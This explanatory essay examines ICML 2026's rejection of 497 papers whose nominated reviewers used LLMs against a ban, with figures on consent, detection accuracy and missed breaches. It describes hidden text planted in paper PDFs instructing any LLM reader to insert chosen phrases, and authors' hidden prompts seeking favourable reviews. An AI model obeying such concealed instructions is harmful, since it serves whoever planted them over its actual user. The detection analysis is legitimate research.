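# Was it fair for ICML 2026 to reject whole papers over one author's use of AI in reviewing?

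## What did ICML do in March 2026?

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a yearly conference where researchers present and publish work on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that learn from data. On 18 March 2026, partway through the review process for that year's conference, the organisers announced that they had rejected 497 papers for reasons unrelated to their content. Each paper had one author nominated to review other people's submissions, and ICML had found that this author used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after being assigned to a policy that banned it. ICML rejected the papers whether or not the other authors knew about this.

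### How a paper gets into ICML

In many sciences a conference talk is a step towards a journal article, but Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe computer science conferences as a final place of publication. They write that ICML and many other conferences review full papers, and that researchers often rank these conferences level with journals or above them. Many of the counts used here come from that study. Its authors include all four of ICML's program chairs, who run the conference's reviewing and decide on acceptances and sanctions, so it does not independently confirm the ICML figures it repeats.

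Acceptance matters to researchers because, as Kim and colleagues note, peer review influences their careers, funding and later opportunities. Fortune (2026) reported that the field regards researchers whose papers win a live presentation at NeurIPS, ICML's sister conference, as part of its elite. In 2026, ICML accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions (26.6%), which came from 76,159 authors. Three years earlier, it had received 6,538 submissions. The 2026 conference, held in Seoul from 6 to 11 July, had drawn 20,456 people in person by its opening day, and ICML (2026) reported that general registration had sold out for the first time.

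In peer review, other researchers in the field judge a paper before it is published. ICML's process is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers. For each paper, the reviewer writes an assessment of its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions and gives a score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The authors then reply, and the reviewers can revise their assessments. An area chair, who oversees the reviewers for a set of papers, reads all of this and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare the borderline cases, and the program chairs make the final decisions.

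In a desk rejection, the organisers end this process early and turn a paper down on procedural grounds, without judging its scientific merit. They usually do this because the paper exceeds the page limit, doesn't follow the required format or reveals its authors' names.

Reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews for the main track alone in 2026, a little under four per paper. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires authors to nominate a reciprocal reviewer for each submission. This is an author who reviews other people's papers in return for having the submission reviewed. The program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), explained in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that they expect authors to "give back to the community" for the reviews that their own papers receive.

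Under ICML's call for papers, a submission was exempt from nominating a reviewer if none of its authors was qualified to review, or if the qualified ones were already committed elsewhere in the conference. To qualify, a person needed research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and at least two earlier peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. A doctoral student could therefore meet the requirement for a paper with much more senior co-authors. Under a new rule for 2026, at most two papers could nominate the same person. Anyone with four or more submissions had to review, even if no paper had nominated them.

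### From submission to decision

ICML 2026 put each reviewer under one of two LLM policies, introduced in *Intro LLM Policy* on 10 December 2025. Policy A bans any use of LLMs in reviewing. Policy B allows reviewers to use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

Authors had to submit an abstract by 23 January 2026 and the full paper by 28 January. They named the reciprocal reviewer on the abstract form, so a paper was tied to one person's reviewing before any reviewing began. After the abstract deadline, they needed special permission to add or remove an author.

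ICML's tentative timetable gave reviewers from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews, and authors were due to begin responding on 24 March. ICML announced the rejections on 18 March in a blog post, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues. The group consisted of the program chairs, the scientific integrity chair and two communications chairs. They acknowledged that some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so most of the reviewers' work on those papers was complete.

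ICML had caught the reviewers by hiding text in the papers' PDFs that instructed any LLM reading the file to put two chosen phrases into the review. When both phrases appeared in a review, a person checked it. ICML counted a review that failed this check (a "flagged review" from here on) as a breach if the reviewer was under Policy A.

On 26 March the organisers corrected the post, added a figure for the chance of a false accusation, and thanked the reviewers who had written to accept responsibility. The remaining papers continued through discussion, and ICML sent authors its decisions on 30 April.

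### The figures and the correction

ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under Policy A, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Of those reviewers, 398 were the nominated reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not the nominated reviewer for any active paper, so ICML rejected no papers because of them.

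The rejected papers outnumber the reviewers because one person could be the nominated reviewer for up to two submissions. If ICML enforced that cap in every case, 299 of the 398 reviewers must have been the nominated reviewer for one rejected paper each, and 99 for two.

In the first version of the post, Agarwal and colleagues wrongly tied the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers and described every one of them as a reciprocal reviewer. Those numbers looked inconsistent, since 506 people who had each been nominated by at least one active paper should account for at least 506 papers. The correction did not change the number of papers or flagged reviews. But readers of the first version would have concluded that every reviewer ICML caught had lost a paper, when about one in five had not.

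ICML has given little detail about the 108. Its reviewers included people the program chairs recruited in advance, people area chairs brought in during the reviewing period, and authors who had to review because they had submitted four or more papers. Anyone in these groups could have used an LLM against the rules without being a paper's nominated reviewer. The correction does not rule out that some of the 108 had their own papers at the conference, with a different author as the nominee.

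Kim and colleagues later put the share of reviewers found in breach at approximately 1–2%, but 506 of the 17,886 reviewers they count is closer to 3%. They do repeat the figures of 398 reviewers and 497 papers, which matter most for the co-authors.

### What happened to the reviews, the reviewers and the papers

ICML deleted every flagged review written under Policy A. This protected papers from reviews that broke the rules, but it also left them with fewer reviews. The organisers warned area chairs that they might have to find replacements.

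If ICML had flagged more than half of a person's reviews, it also removed that person from the reviewer pool and deleted all of their reviews, including the unflagged ones. This happened to 51 of the 506 reviewers. The other 455 stayed in the pool, and their unflagged reviews still counted.

The third consequence affected people other than the reviewer. ICML desk-rejected a paper if its designated reciprocal reviewer had written even one flagged review. The threshold for removing someone from the reviewer pool was much higher, so a person with one flagged review out of six remained a reviewer, while the paper they were nominated for was rejected. The organisers foresaw that reviewers who had just lost a paper might stop answering messages about the papers they were still supposed to be reviewing.

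This added to the area chairs' already heavy workload. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, Lei Mao (2026) reported overseeing 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and said that one of them was desk-rejected in this way. Mao also found it confusing that ICML did not tell area chairs which policy each paper was under.

The organisers found only that each flagged reviewer had used an LLM at some point while composing a review, which broke a rule the reviewer had agreed to. They wrote that they were "not making a judgment call" on "the quality of flagged reviews or the reviewers’ intentions", so a thoughtful review written with some help from a chatbot counted as the same offence as a review pasted whole from one. ICML did not claim that the 398 reviewers had set out to cheat, and it made no finding about their co-authors.

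### Two misreadings

News reports of the rejections were short and easy to misunderstand. Semafor began by reporting that a major conference had rejected hundreds of papers "after revealing that the authors used AI". A reader who stopped there would think that AI had written the papers, though the next lines explain that the AI use was in reviewing. ICML allows authors to use LLMs in their research and writing as long as they take full responsibility for the content, and it rejected none of the 497 papers because of how they were written. Semafor also reported that about 2% of authors were caught, but that figure is the share of papers rejected. The 398 nominated reviewers make up about 0.5% of the conference's authors.

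The other misreading concerns which papers were rejected. Mao described the penalty as falling on "the papers from the reviewers who violate the policy", which could easily mean everything such a reviewer had co-authored. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference's code of conduct for authors and reviewers, did allow the organisers to desk-reject every submission on which a reviewer who broke the LLM policy was an author. By ICML's account, they rejected only the papers for which that person was the designated reciprocal reviewer. If a researcher had five submissions and was the designated reviewer for two, a flagged review meant that those two were rejected and the other three stayed under consideration.

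The evidence for the narrower reading is decent, though all of it comes from the organisers. Agarwal and colleagues tie rejection to a submission's designated reviewer, and they explain in a correction that the 108 led to no rejections because no active paper had nominated them. The totals are consistent with this too, since 398 people with a cap of two papers each could have led to at most 796 rejections. Elsewhere in the same post, they refer more loosely to the "submissions of the 398 reciprocal reviewers". The post contains no list of rejected papers that an outsider could check against the nominations.

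### How many co-authors lost a paper?

No public count of the affected co-authors has come to light. The announcement gives the number of papers and reviewers, but not the number of co-authors or how many of the 497 papers had none. ICML's communications chairs, Kamath, Gorman and Emerson (2026), wrote in *What the ICML 2026 Communications Chairs Were Up To* that they intended the blog to be the definitive source for significant announcements, so it would be the natural place for a figure. They also wrote that some smaller updates went out only on social media.

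On a rough estimate from the conference's totals, co-authors very probably outnumbered the 398 reviewers whose conduct led to the rejections. ICML received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 different authors, so the average paper must have had at least three authors, and probably more, because many people appear on several papers. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, their author lists had more than 1,500 places. Subtracting one place per paper for the nominated reviewer leaves about 1,000 for co-authors, which is a low estimate. The number of individual co-authors could be smaller, since some may have been on more than one rejected paper, and papers whose reviewers broke the rule may not resemble the average.

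## What had reviewers and co-authors agreed to?

ICML's defence of the rejections relies heavily on consent. In the announcement, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the reviewers had broken rules they "had previously explicitly agreed to", and they repeated the point several times. They made no such claim about the co-authors, who lost the same papers. ICML had asked reviewers to choose a policy and confirm that they had followed it. It had asked much less of co-authors, so the argument from consent is weaker for them.

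### The published penalties

Kim and colleagues note that ICML prohibited all LLM use in reviewing in 2025, so Policy A continued the old rule and Policy B relaxed it. On its 2026 policy page, ICML excused only inadvertent use under Policy A, through tools such as web search or a grammar checker. Any other departure from the assigned policy was a breach of academic integrity, and the program chairs could respond with measures against reviewers "including the desk rejection of their own submissions".

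In *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML made a broader threat that if reviewers who are also authors neglect their duties, it might desk-reject every submission on which they are an author. The rule covers all reviewers, nominated or not, and ICML's examples of neglect include missed deadlines, low-quality reviews and breaches of the LLM policy. The same page says that submissions "must be evaluated only for their contents", which a rejected co-author might cite in objection. The organisers could reply that a desk rejection is not an evaluation, and that they had warned authors that a paper's merit would not prevent its rejection.

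ICML used only part of this power when it rejected just the papers whose nominated reviewer was flagged. The published rules had not described this narrower penalty. An author who read them would have learned that any co-author who reviewed could put the paper at risk, but not that rejection would depend on who was nominated or that one flagged review would be enough. The words "may" and "might" left these decisions to the program chairs.

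As submissions opened in January, Agarwal and colleagues also warned of "cascading desk rejections", in which one offending paper can lead to the rejection of every other paper by any of its authors. They told group leaders, senior researchers named on many papers from one laboratory, that they could lose all their papers "regardless of whether they were aware" of the abuse. This is the clearest statement in the rules that ignorance is no defence.

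The warning doesn't quite fit the March cases, though, because it concerns abuse through submissions, such as collusion, low-quality AI-generated papers and prompt injection (hidden text meant to manipulate an LLM, for instance into writing a favourable review). In a separate paragraph on reviewers who fail in their duties, the program chairs wrote that all of a reviewer's papers might be desk-rejected, but did not mention what co-authors knew. In *Peer-review Ethics*, too, ICML applied the words "regardless whether all authors knew about it" only to prompt injection. Still, a penalty on all of a reviewer's papers obviously affects co-authors, and a group leader who had read the January post could hardly have expected ICML to accept ignorance as an excuse.

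### What authors could read before the deadline

*Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) presented the two policies seven weeks before the full-paper deadline of 28 January 2026. The penalties appeared in several places, and archived copies establish some of the dates better than others.

| Date | Document | Penalty described |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Post introducing the two policies | Reported violations "will be penalized"; no penalty named |
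| 12 December 2025 | Call for papers | Reviewers who participate inadequately may lose their own submissions, whether or not a paper nominated them |
| January 2026, as submissions opened | Post on what was new in peer review | All papers of a reviewer who fails in their duties might be desk-rejected |
| 7 February 2026 (archived copy) | LLM policy page | Breaking the assigned policy may lead to desk rejection of the reviewer's own submissions |
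| 30 April 2026 (archived copy) | *Peer-review Ethics* | Breach of the LLM policy counts as neglect; all of the reviewer's submissions are at risk |

The general threat was therefore public before anyone had to submit. The specific link between LLM use and desk rejection is harder to date. The introductory post refers readers to the policy page, so the page existed in December, but the copy that contains the enforcement clause dates from ten days after the deadline. The copy of *Peer-review Ethics* dates from after the rejections, and no copy from before the deadline has been found. Some version was probably online by the time of the January post, which refers readers to it for details.

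This gap hardly matters for reviewers, because the enforcement clause was public five days before the reviewing period began. But authors deciding in January whether to submit may have had to infer that breaking the LLM policy was one of the failures that could get their paper rejected. That would not have been difficult, but ICML's examples of such failures in the call for papers were late reviews and "highly insufficient or inappropriate reviews", and a competent review that a chatbot helped polish is neither late nor obviously insufficient.

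### How reviewers came under Policy A

Before matching papers to reviewers, ICML asked main-track reviewers which policy they wanted. Kim and colleagues report that of the 16,824 people given this choice, 2,726 (16.2%) preferred A, 5,711 (33.9%) preferred B and 8,387 (49.9%) were okay with either. ICML then put 63.0% of all its reviewers under A.

So many reviewers ended up under Policy A because of how ICML matched papers. Authors required Policy A for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%), and ICML moved another 1,686 papers to A at random for an experiment on the effects of the two policies. Each reviewer had one policy for all of their papers, so ICML put a reviewer who had accepted either policy under A if even one of their papers needed it. If none did, ICML assigned the policy at random.

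Kim and colleagues do not publish a full breakdown of the reviewers under the ban, but their counts are enough to work one out. The total is 11,263, which matches the 63.0% they report.

| How the reviewer came under the ban | Reviewers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred Policy A | 2,726 | 24% |
| Accepted either policy, and had at least one paper that needed A | 6,467 | 57% |
| Accepted either policy, and ICML assigned A at random | 1,008 | 9% |
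| Joined during the reviewing period, with no choice of policy | 486 | 4% |
| Reviewed for the position track, with no choice of policy | 576 | 5% |

(The position track is for papers that argue for a viewpoint about the field. It had its own reviewers, and ICML banned all of them from using LLMs.)

Roughly three in four of the reviewers under the ban had not named Policy A as their preference. That does not make "explicitly agreed" false, because someone who ticks "I am okay with either" has agreed to follow A if assigned to it. About nine in ten of these reviewers had ticked either that box or the one for A. A reviewer who wanted a chatbot's help with wording could usually have asked for B and got it. ICML's policy page reserved the right to move people from B to A, but Agarwal and colleagues state that it did not do this to anyone who strongly preferred B, and the counts support this.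 In the December post, the organisers had described reviewers as "(largely) opting in" to Policy A, which is more accurate than the wording they used in March.

Agarwal and colleagues made one mistake in their March account when they wrote that the only reviewers under Policy A were people who had selected A or "either". ICML also required A of the 486 reviewers whom area chairs invited during the reviewing period, though they could presumably have declined. Authors nominated reviewers in January, so few of the 486 are likely to have been nominated, and the mistake probably matters little for the 398 reviewers whose papers ICML rejected. ICML has not said how many of the 506 flagged reviewers came under Policy A by each route.

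### The reminders and the signed statement

Whatever a reviewer had ticked in January, the policy would have been hard to miss later. According to Kim and colleagues, the reviewing website showed each reviewer their assigned policy on the main reviewer page, and a reminder appeared at the bottom of the first page of every submission. On the main-track review form, ICML then required reviewers to affirm, in a single statement, that they had "strictly followed the actual policy assigned to me" and to acknowledge that any deviation "can lead to desk rejection of my own submissions".

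This is the best evidence for ICML's claim, and it covers the late recruits too. Main-track reviewers had to affirm the statement each time they submitted a review, so someone with three flagged reviews had given ICML the same false assurance three times, if ICML was right about the LLM use. The statement was less useful as a warning, because reviewers reached it only when filling in the form, possibly after using an LLM, so the earlier reminders had to serve as the warning.

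Some reviewers may still have been confused. In an anonymous survey in July, 124 of 1,281 reviewers (9.7%) told Kim and colleagues that they were unsure which policy they had been under. This was about two months after reviewing ended, so some had probably forgotten, and others may not have wanted to answer. ICML also excluded the reviewers it had caught, so the figure does not show how many of them were confused.

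### The reciprocity rule

Co-authors could limit a reviewer's choice of policy. If a paper required Policy A, every reviewer among its authors had to be willing to follow it too. The principle is that people who want other researchers to review their work without LLMs should offer the same in return. Without the rule, ICML also might not have had enough reviewers for the papers that required Policy A.

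Under the rule, ICML could reject a paper over a ban that only another paper's authors had asked for. Suppose a doctoral student has a vision paper with one group of co-authors and a theory paper with another. The vision group requires Policy A, so the student must be willing to follow it. The theory group is happy with Policy B and nominates the student as its reciprocal reviewer. The student will very probably be assigned Policy A, as were 89% of the reviewers who accepted either policy. If the student then polishes a review with a chatbot and ICML flags it, ICML rejects the theory paper. There is no public figure for how many of the 8,387 reviewers who accepted either policy did so because a co-author demanded it.

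The organisers had evidence that researchers approved of the reciprocity rule. In November 2025 they ran two anonymous surveys of ICML 2025 reviewers. The first went to 1,100 reviewers chosen at random, of whom 150 replied, and the second went to another 500, of whom 74 replied. In the December post, Agarwal and colleagues reported that respondents "universally viewed" the rule as fair.

About one in seven of the people contacted replied, and the later choices suggest the replies were a poor guide to the whole community's preferences. In the second survey, about 40% said they strongly preferred Policy A as reviewers, and about half said they would require it as authors. In the actual choice, 16% of reviewers preferred A, and authors required it for 29% of papers.

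The more important limit is that the organisers asked whether authors who demand a review without LLMs should have to write reviews on the same terms. Someone could easily agree with that and still object to rejecting a co-author's paper when a reviewer breaks the rule, and the December post reports no question about that penalty.

The surveys gave the organisers reason to expect breaches. The organisers asked reviewers who preferred B whether they would comply if they had to follow A, and concluded that non-compliance would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", though they advised taking the answers with "a giant grain of salt". About 40% of respondents also said they would be hampered without LLM help in writing and might stop reviewing.

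### What co-authors agreed to

Co-authors who were not reviewing had no equivalent of the statement on the review form. In the author instructions, ICML said it would ask authors to confirm that their submissions followed its code of conduct. It did not mention there that a paper could be rejected over a co-author's reviewing, though it referred readers to the call for papers for further policies. Under *Peer-review Ethics*, the submitting author had to make sure that all co-authors had approved the final manuscript and agreed to its submission. It is reasonable to treat that as agreement to the conference's published terms, but co-authors gave it indirectly, through a colleague who may never have brought up reviewing.

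The nominee had to agree to serve as a reviewer, but the published rules did not require the other authors to approve the choice. ICML showed only the nominee which policy they were under. Co-authors knew whether their own paper required Policy A, but they had to ask the nominee to find out whether using a chatbot would be a breach.

Most of this was also decided after they had committed themselves. ICML closed author lists on 23 January and assigned papers to reviewers between 29 January and 11 February. Authors could correct a nomination for a limited time, but after that, withdrawing the paper was the only sure way out.

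Co-authors had some influence, since they could discuss the nomination, choose someone reliable and keep Policy B available by not requiring Policy A. ICML can fairly argue that authors who took the call for papers seriously would have had that discussion, and that it cannot check whether each of 76,159 authors has read the rules. Most institutions hold people to published terms even if they signed up without reading them.

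### Could authors have refused?

To submit a paper, authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer if any was qualified and available, and ICML could desk-reject the paper if they didn't. The nominee could not ask for a lighter reviewing load. Authors who disliked these terms could have submitted elsewhere, but other major venues had similar rules. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) describes the policy of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading conference in the field. Authors had to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer for each submission, and the submission would be desk-rejected if the nominee was "irresponsible". The paper treats the choice of nominee as a mathematical problem, in which each author has some probability of being irresponsible and the group wants to lose as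 few papers as possible.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, had a related rule. Its *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) required all authors to register as reviewers or area chairs unless they already held a more senior role. The service would automatically desk-reject papers whose authors missed the deadline for registering or for completing their reviewing checklists. Reviewers whose reviews were late would at first only lose access to the reviews of their own papers.

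An author who wanted to publish at a leading conference without depending on a co-author's conduct as a reviewer had fewer alternatives than the word "agreed" suggests, though these are only two venues and neither rule was specifically about LLMs. The choice was hardest for junior researchers, who need publications most and are in a weak position to tell a supervisor that the paper should go elsewhere.

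The reviewers have little ground to complain that they did not know the rules. Most had a choice of policy, and they were reminded repeatedly and had to affirm a statement with each main-track review. Co-authors who read the rules were also warned, though less specifically, that they could lose the paper if a colleague failed as a reviewer. These warnings count in ICML's favour, because an unforeseeable penalty would have been worse.

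However, announcing a rule in advance does not make it reasonable. If a conference announced that it would reject every paper from a university when one of that university's reviewers missed a deadline, the rule would be bad even though everyone who submitted had notice. ICML has to justify its rule on other grounds, such as the harm it prevents and whether co-authors could realistically have done anything about the reviewer's conduct.

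## How sure was ICML, and how many did it miss?

ICML's reasons for the penalty wouldn't matter if it had accused the wrong people. It designed its detection test to flag reviewers who hadn't used an LLM only extremely rarely, and there is strong evidence that this worked. As a result, the test missed many breaches, probably most of them.

### How the test worked

ICML took its method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025). One of that paper's four authors, Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, was also ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair. The researchers reasoned that someone who wants an LLM to write a review will usually give it the submission's PDF. The organisers distribute that PDF, so they can add a hidden instruction that an LLM will read.

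Agarwal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues describe how ICML carried out this hidden-phrase test:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They added hidden text to the paper's PDF, telling any LLM that read it to include both phrases in the review.
4. Software searched each submitted review for the two phrases belonging to that paper.
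5. If both appeared, a person read the review and looked for an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer who had noticed the hidden text and was reporting it.

Shortly before the submission deadline, the organisers tested the instructions on leading LLMs. Agarwal and colleagues write that the instructions worked over 80% of the time for most models. Even a reviewer who pasted in an LLM's output unchanged therefore had some chance of escaping detection.

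### How likely was a false accusation?

The organisers draw the hidden phrases at random, which protects honest reviewers. Rao and colleagues point out that a detector based on writing style can accuse the same honest person again and again, because someone who naturally writes like an LLM does so in every review. The hidden-phrase test doesn't have this problem, because the draw doesn't depend on how anyone writes. A reviewer who never gave the paper to an LLM can produce a match only by happening to use the phrases that were drawn.

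Rao and colleagues prove a limit on how often this can happen. Suppose the organisers draw one phrase at random for a paper from a dictionary of N phrases, and an honest review of that paper contains k of the N. The chance that the review contains the drawn phrase is k/N. The sum of k/N over all reviews is an upper limit on the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false accusation among all the reviews tested. The proof makes no assumption about how people write, because the organisers can count the dictionary phrases in the actual reviews. If the limit is too high, they can exclude the reviews or phrases that contribute most to it, provided they do this before checking which phrases they drew.

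The researchers tried this on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 28,028 from ICLR 2024. The papers being reviewed contained none of the researchers' hidden text, so any match was a coincidence. With a dictionary of 1,000 rare technical terms, the average 2021 review contained 4.6 of them, and about 0.4% of reviews contained the term drawn for their paper, much as the formula predicts. At that rate, testing the roughly 53,000 reviews that ICML checked under Policy A would produce more than 200 false accusations. With a dictionary of 109,989 made-up citations (a surname and a year), reviews almost never contained any of them, and the researchers found no false matches. When they used the full procedure for limiting the family-wise error rate, they made no false accusations with any of their dictionaries.

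ICML lowered the risk further by requiring two phrases and using a larger dictionary. There are about 14.4 billion possible pairs of phrases, and Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of drawing any particular pair at less than one in ten billion. The chance of a false accusation can be higher, because an honest review may contain several dictionary phrases and the organisers might have drawn any pair of them.

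An honest review is likely to contain more of the dictionary phrases if they are ordinary ones, but the announcement does not list them. NeurIPS used a similar test a few months later, after Shah had shared ICML's method with its organisers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some of the NeurIPS phrases were as plain as "The claims of the paper". If ICML's phrases were similar, an honest review could easily have contained a few.

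In the 26 March update, Agarwal and colleagues gave the family-wise error rate as 1 in 10,000 but did not publish the calculation. The table below is an illustration, not ICML's calculation, and assumes that every honest review contains the same number of dictionary phrases by chance.

| Dictionary phrases in each honest review | Pairs of phrases in each review | Chance of any false match in 53,000 reviews |
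|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | about 1 in 270,000 |
| 8 | 28 | about 1 in 9,700 |
| 20 | 190 | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 1 in 220 |

With eight phrases per review, the chance of a false match is 28 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 516 million, for each review. Across 53,000 reviews, the chance of at least one is about 1 in 9,700, which is very close to ICML's figure. A few reviews with unusually many phrases would raise the risk, but even if every review contained 50, the chance of even one coincidental match anywhere in the conference would be under half a percent.

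ICML's figure is the chance of even one false match across all 53,000 honest reviews. It is easy to misread as the error rate for each review, which would mean ICML should have expected about five false matches.

The results also provide some evidence that the matches were not coincidences. Kim and colleagues report that the test flagged around 1.5% of reviews under Policy A and around 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under Policy B, which allowed reviewers to give papers to an LLM. Coincidental matches should have been about equally common under both policies.

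The 1 in 10,000 figure covers only coincidental matches, not software faults or mistakes in the human check. An honest reviewer who found the hidden text and quoted it in a complaint would match both phrases, and would depend on the checker to notice that they were quoting it. That shouldn't be hard, since a complaint about hidden instructions reads very differently from a review that simply uses the two phrases. However, the announcement doesn't report how many matches the checkers dismissed, or whether more than one person looked at each.

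Some caution is reasonable because Shah helped develop the test, ran it at ICML, and co-wrote both the announcement and Kim and colleagues' study. But anyone can check the proof, and Rao and colleagues have made their code public. An outsider still cannot repeat ICML's own calculation without the dictionary and the reviews.

### Would an ordinary AI detector have been better?

ICML did not use general AI-text detectors, which estimate from the writing itself whether an LLM produced it. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five such detectors on 50,156 reviews in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. (Shah is also a co-author.) They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before LLMs could have helped. They then had LLMs produce reviews of the same papers, with human input ranging from none to a complete review that the LLM only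 polished.

Two commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, did best. Pangram correctly labelled all the human-written reviews as human, while GPTZero labelled 1% of them as AI-written. An error rate of 1% would have meant about 530 false accusations among 53,000 honest reviews. Pangram's developers report that it wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 human-written texts. This rate does apply to each text, so ICML should have expected about five false accusations if all the reviews were honest. The hidden-phrase test almost certainly produced no false accusations by coincidence.

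Polished reviews were harder for the detectors to classify. Pangram labelled 3.1% of them as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. If a conference with a rule like Policy B, which allows polishing, acted on those labels, it would accuse reviewers who had followed the rules. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce such rules with detectors.

Under a complete ban, even polishing a review with an LLM is a breach, and the larger problem is undetected breaches. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human-written. GPTZero missed only 10.5%, but it also produced more false positives. ICML therefore chose its test well if its priority was to protect honest reviewers.

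### What does a match prove?

If a review contains both phrases and the reviewer is not reporting the hidden text, the PDF almost certainly went through an LLM and some of the output ended up in the review. Policy A's exception for inadvertent use probably doesn't explain a match, because a grammar checker correcting the reviewer's own sentences would be unlikely to add two phrases hidden in someone else's paper.

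A match supports Agarwal and colleagues' finding that the reviewer used an LLM at some point, but it does not show how much of the review came from the LLM. They sometimes describe the flagged reviews as "LLM generated", which goes beyond the evidence.

They also suggest that the test may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses", in which a reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM and copies the output. This is a reasonable guess about the typical case, but it doesn't establish what any particular reviewer did.

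A match doesn't identify who used the LLM, either. If a reviewer asked a doctoral student to help with a review and the student used a chatbot, the two phrases could still appear. ICML says on its policy page that reviewers are fully responsible for everything in their reviews, so this would probably not have been a defence, though it would affect how much the reviewer was to blame.

### Was it wrong to hide instructions in the papers?

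ICML hid instructions to LLMs in submitted papers, which it forbids authors to do. Its purpose was different from theirs, although this looks like a double standard. Authors who hide instructions want a favourable review, and Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) that such prompts have appeared in published papers. ICML's text asked for two phrases in the review and did not tell the LLM how to assess the paper.

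The hidden text also did not lead anyone to break the rule, because it had no effect until a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM, and by then a reviewer under Policy A had already broken it.

A stronger objection is that covert tests damage trust. When NeurIPS used hidden prompts later in 2026, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, criticised the organisers for designing "a trap that presumes bad faith" and treating reviewers as suspects. The Transmitter also quotes Shah, who defends hidden prompts as "viable and feasible" and cites the hundreds of reviewers ICML identified.

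Auer is worried about reviewers' trust in the organisers, but the ICML organisers were also responsible for keeping the trust of authors who had asked for reviews without LLMs and couldn't check whether they were getting them. The organisers expected some breaches, and it would have been hard for them to promise authors a ban and then not check whether reviewers were following it.

Hidden prompts can also harm innocent authors. Auer told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading a discussion of them online. A reviewer who saw only one such paper might never have realised the mistake. The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. Agarwal and colleagues do not mention a similar case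 at ICML, but one could have happened, since reviewers could not tell from the text alone who had added a hidden prompt.

The harm to Policy B reviewers was smaller. The Transmitter reports that Shah's team put hidden prompts into all the submissions, so an LLM could add odd phrases to the output of a reviewer who was using it as ICML allowed.

Agarwal and colleagues write that the detection method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. But ICML did not say on its policy page that it would test reviews. It could have warned reviewers there without giving any details, and some might then have decided not to risk breaking the rules. That would have been much better for a co-author than having a colleague caught.

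### How many breaches did ICML miss?

The most useful evidence is an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran in July 2026. It received 1,486 valid replies from reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) said they had used an LLM. ICML had not caught any of these 165, since the survey left out the reviewers it caught.

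This gives a rough estimate of how many violators ICML missed. ICML caught 506 of the 11,263 reviewers under the ban, which leaves 10,757. If 22.5% of those also used an LLM, ICML missed about 2,400 people and caught about 17% of the roughly 2,900 violators.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, and those who had won a Gold award for their reviewing made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers. Kim and colleagues adjusted for this and got 23.3%, almost the same, but they could not adjust for everything that affects who replies. Reviewers who had broken the rule may have ignored the survey or denied breaking the rule, even anonymously. On the other hand, some respondents may have counted uses that the policy excused, or misremembered which policy they were under.

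The survey would have to be very misleading to change the main conclusion. ICML would have caught half of the violators only if the true violation rate among the reviewers it did not catch were 4.7%, about a fifth of the rate respondents reported.

It is less clear how many serious breaches ICML missed. Among reviewers under either policy who reported using LLMs, the most common uses were polishing their own text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%). Many of the undetected breaches of Policy A were probably of these kinds. ICML may have caught a larger share of the reviewers who had an LLM write the whole review, since the test was best suited to finding them.

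As part of their experiment on the two policies, Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram. It classified 59.0% of reviews as human-written when the reviewer had chosen Policy A, which banned AI completely, and 47.4% when the reviewer had accepted either policy and was assigned A. Pangram therefore detected some AI involvement in about half of the reviews written under the ban.

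| Evidence from Policy A | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-phrase test (Agarwal and colleagues) | Flagged reviews | 1.5% of reviews |
| Hidden-phrase test (Agarwal and colleagues) | People with at least one flagged review | 4.5% of reviewers |
| Anonymous survey (Kim and colleagues) | Uncaught reviewers who said they used an LLM | 22.5% of respondents |
| Pangram (Kim and colleagues) | Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-written or mixed | about 50% of reviews |

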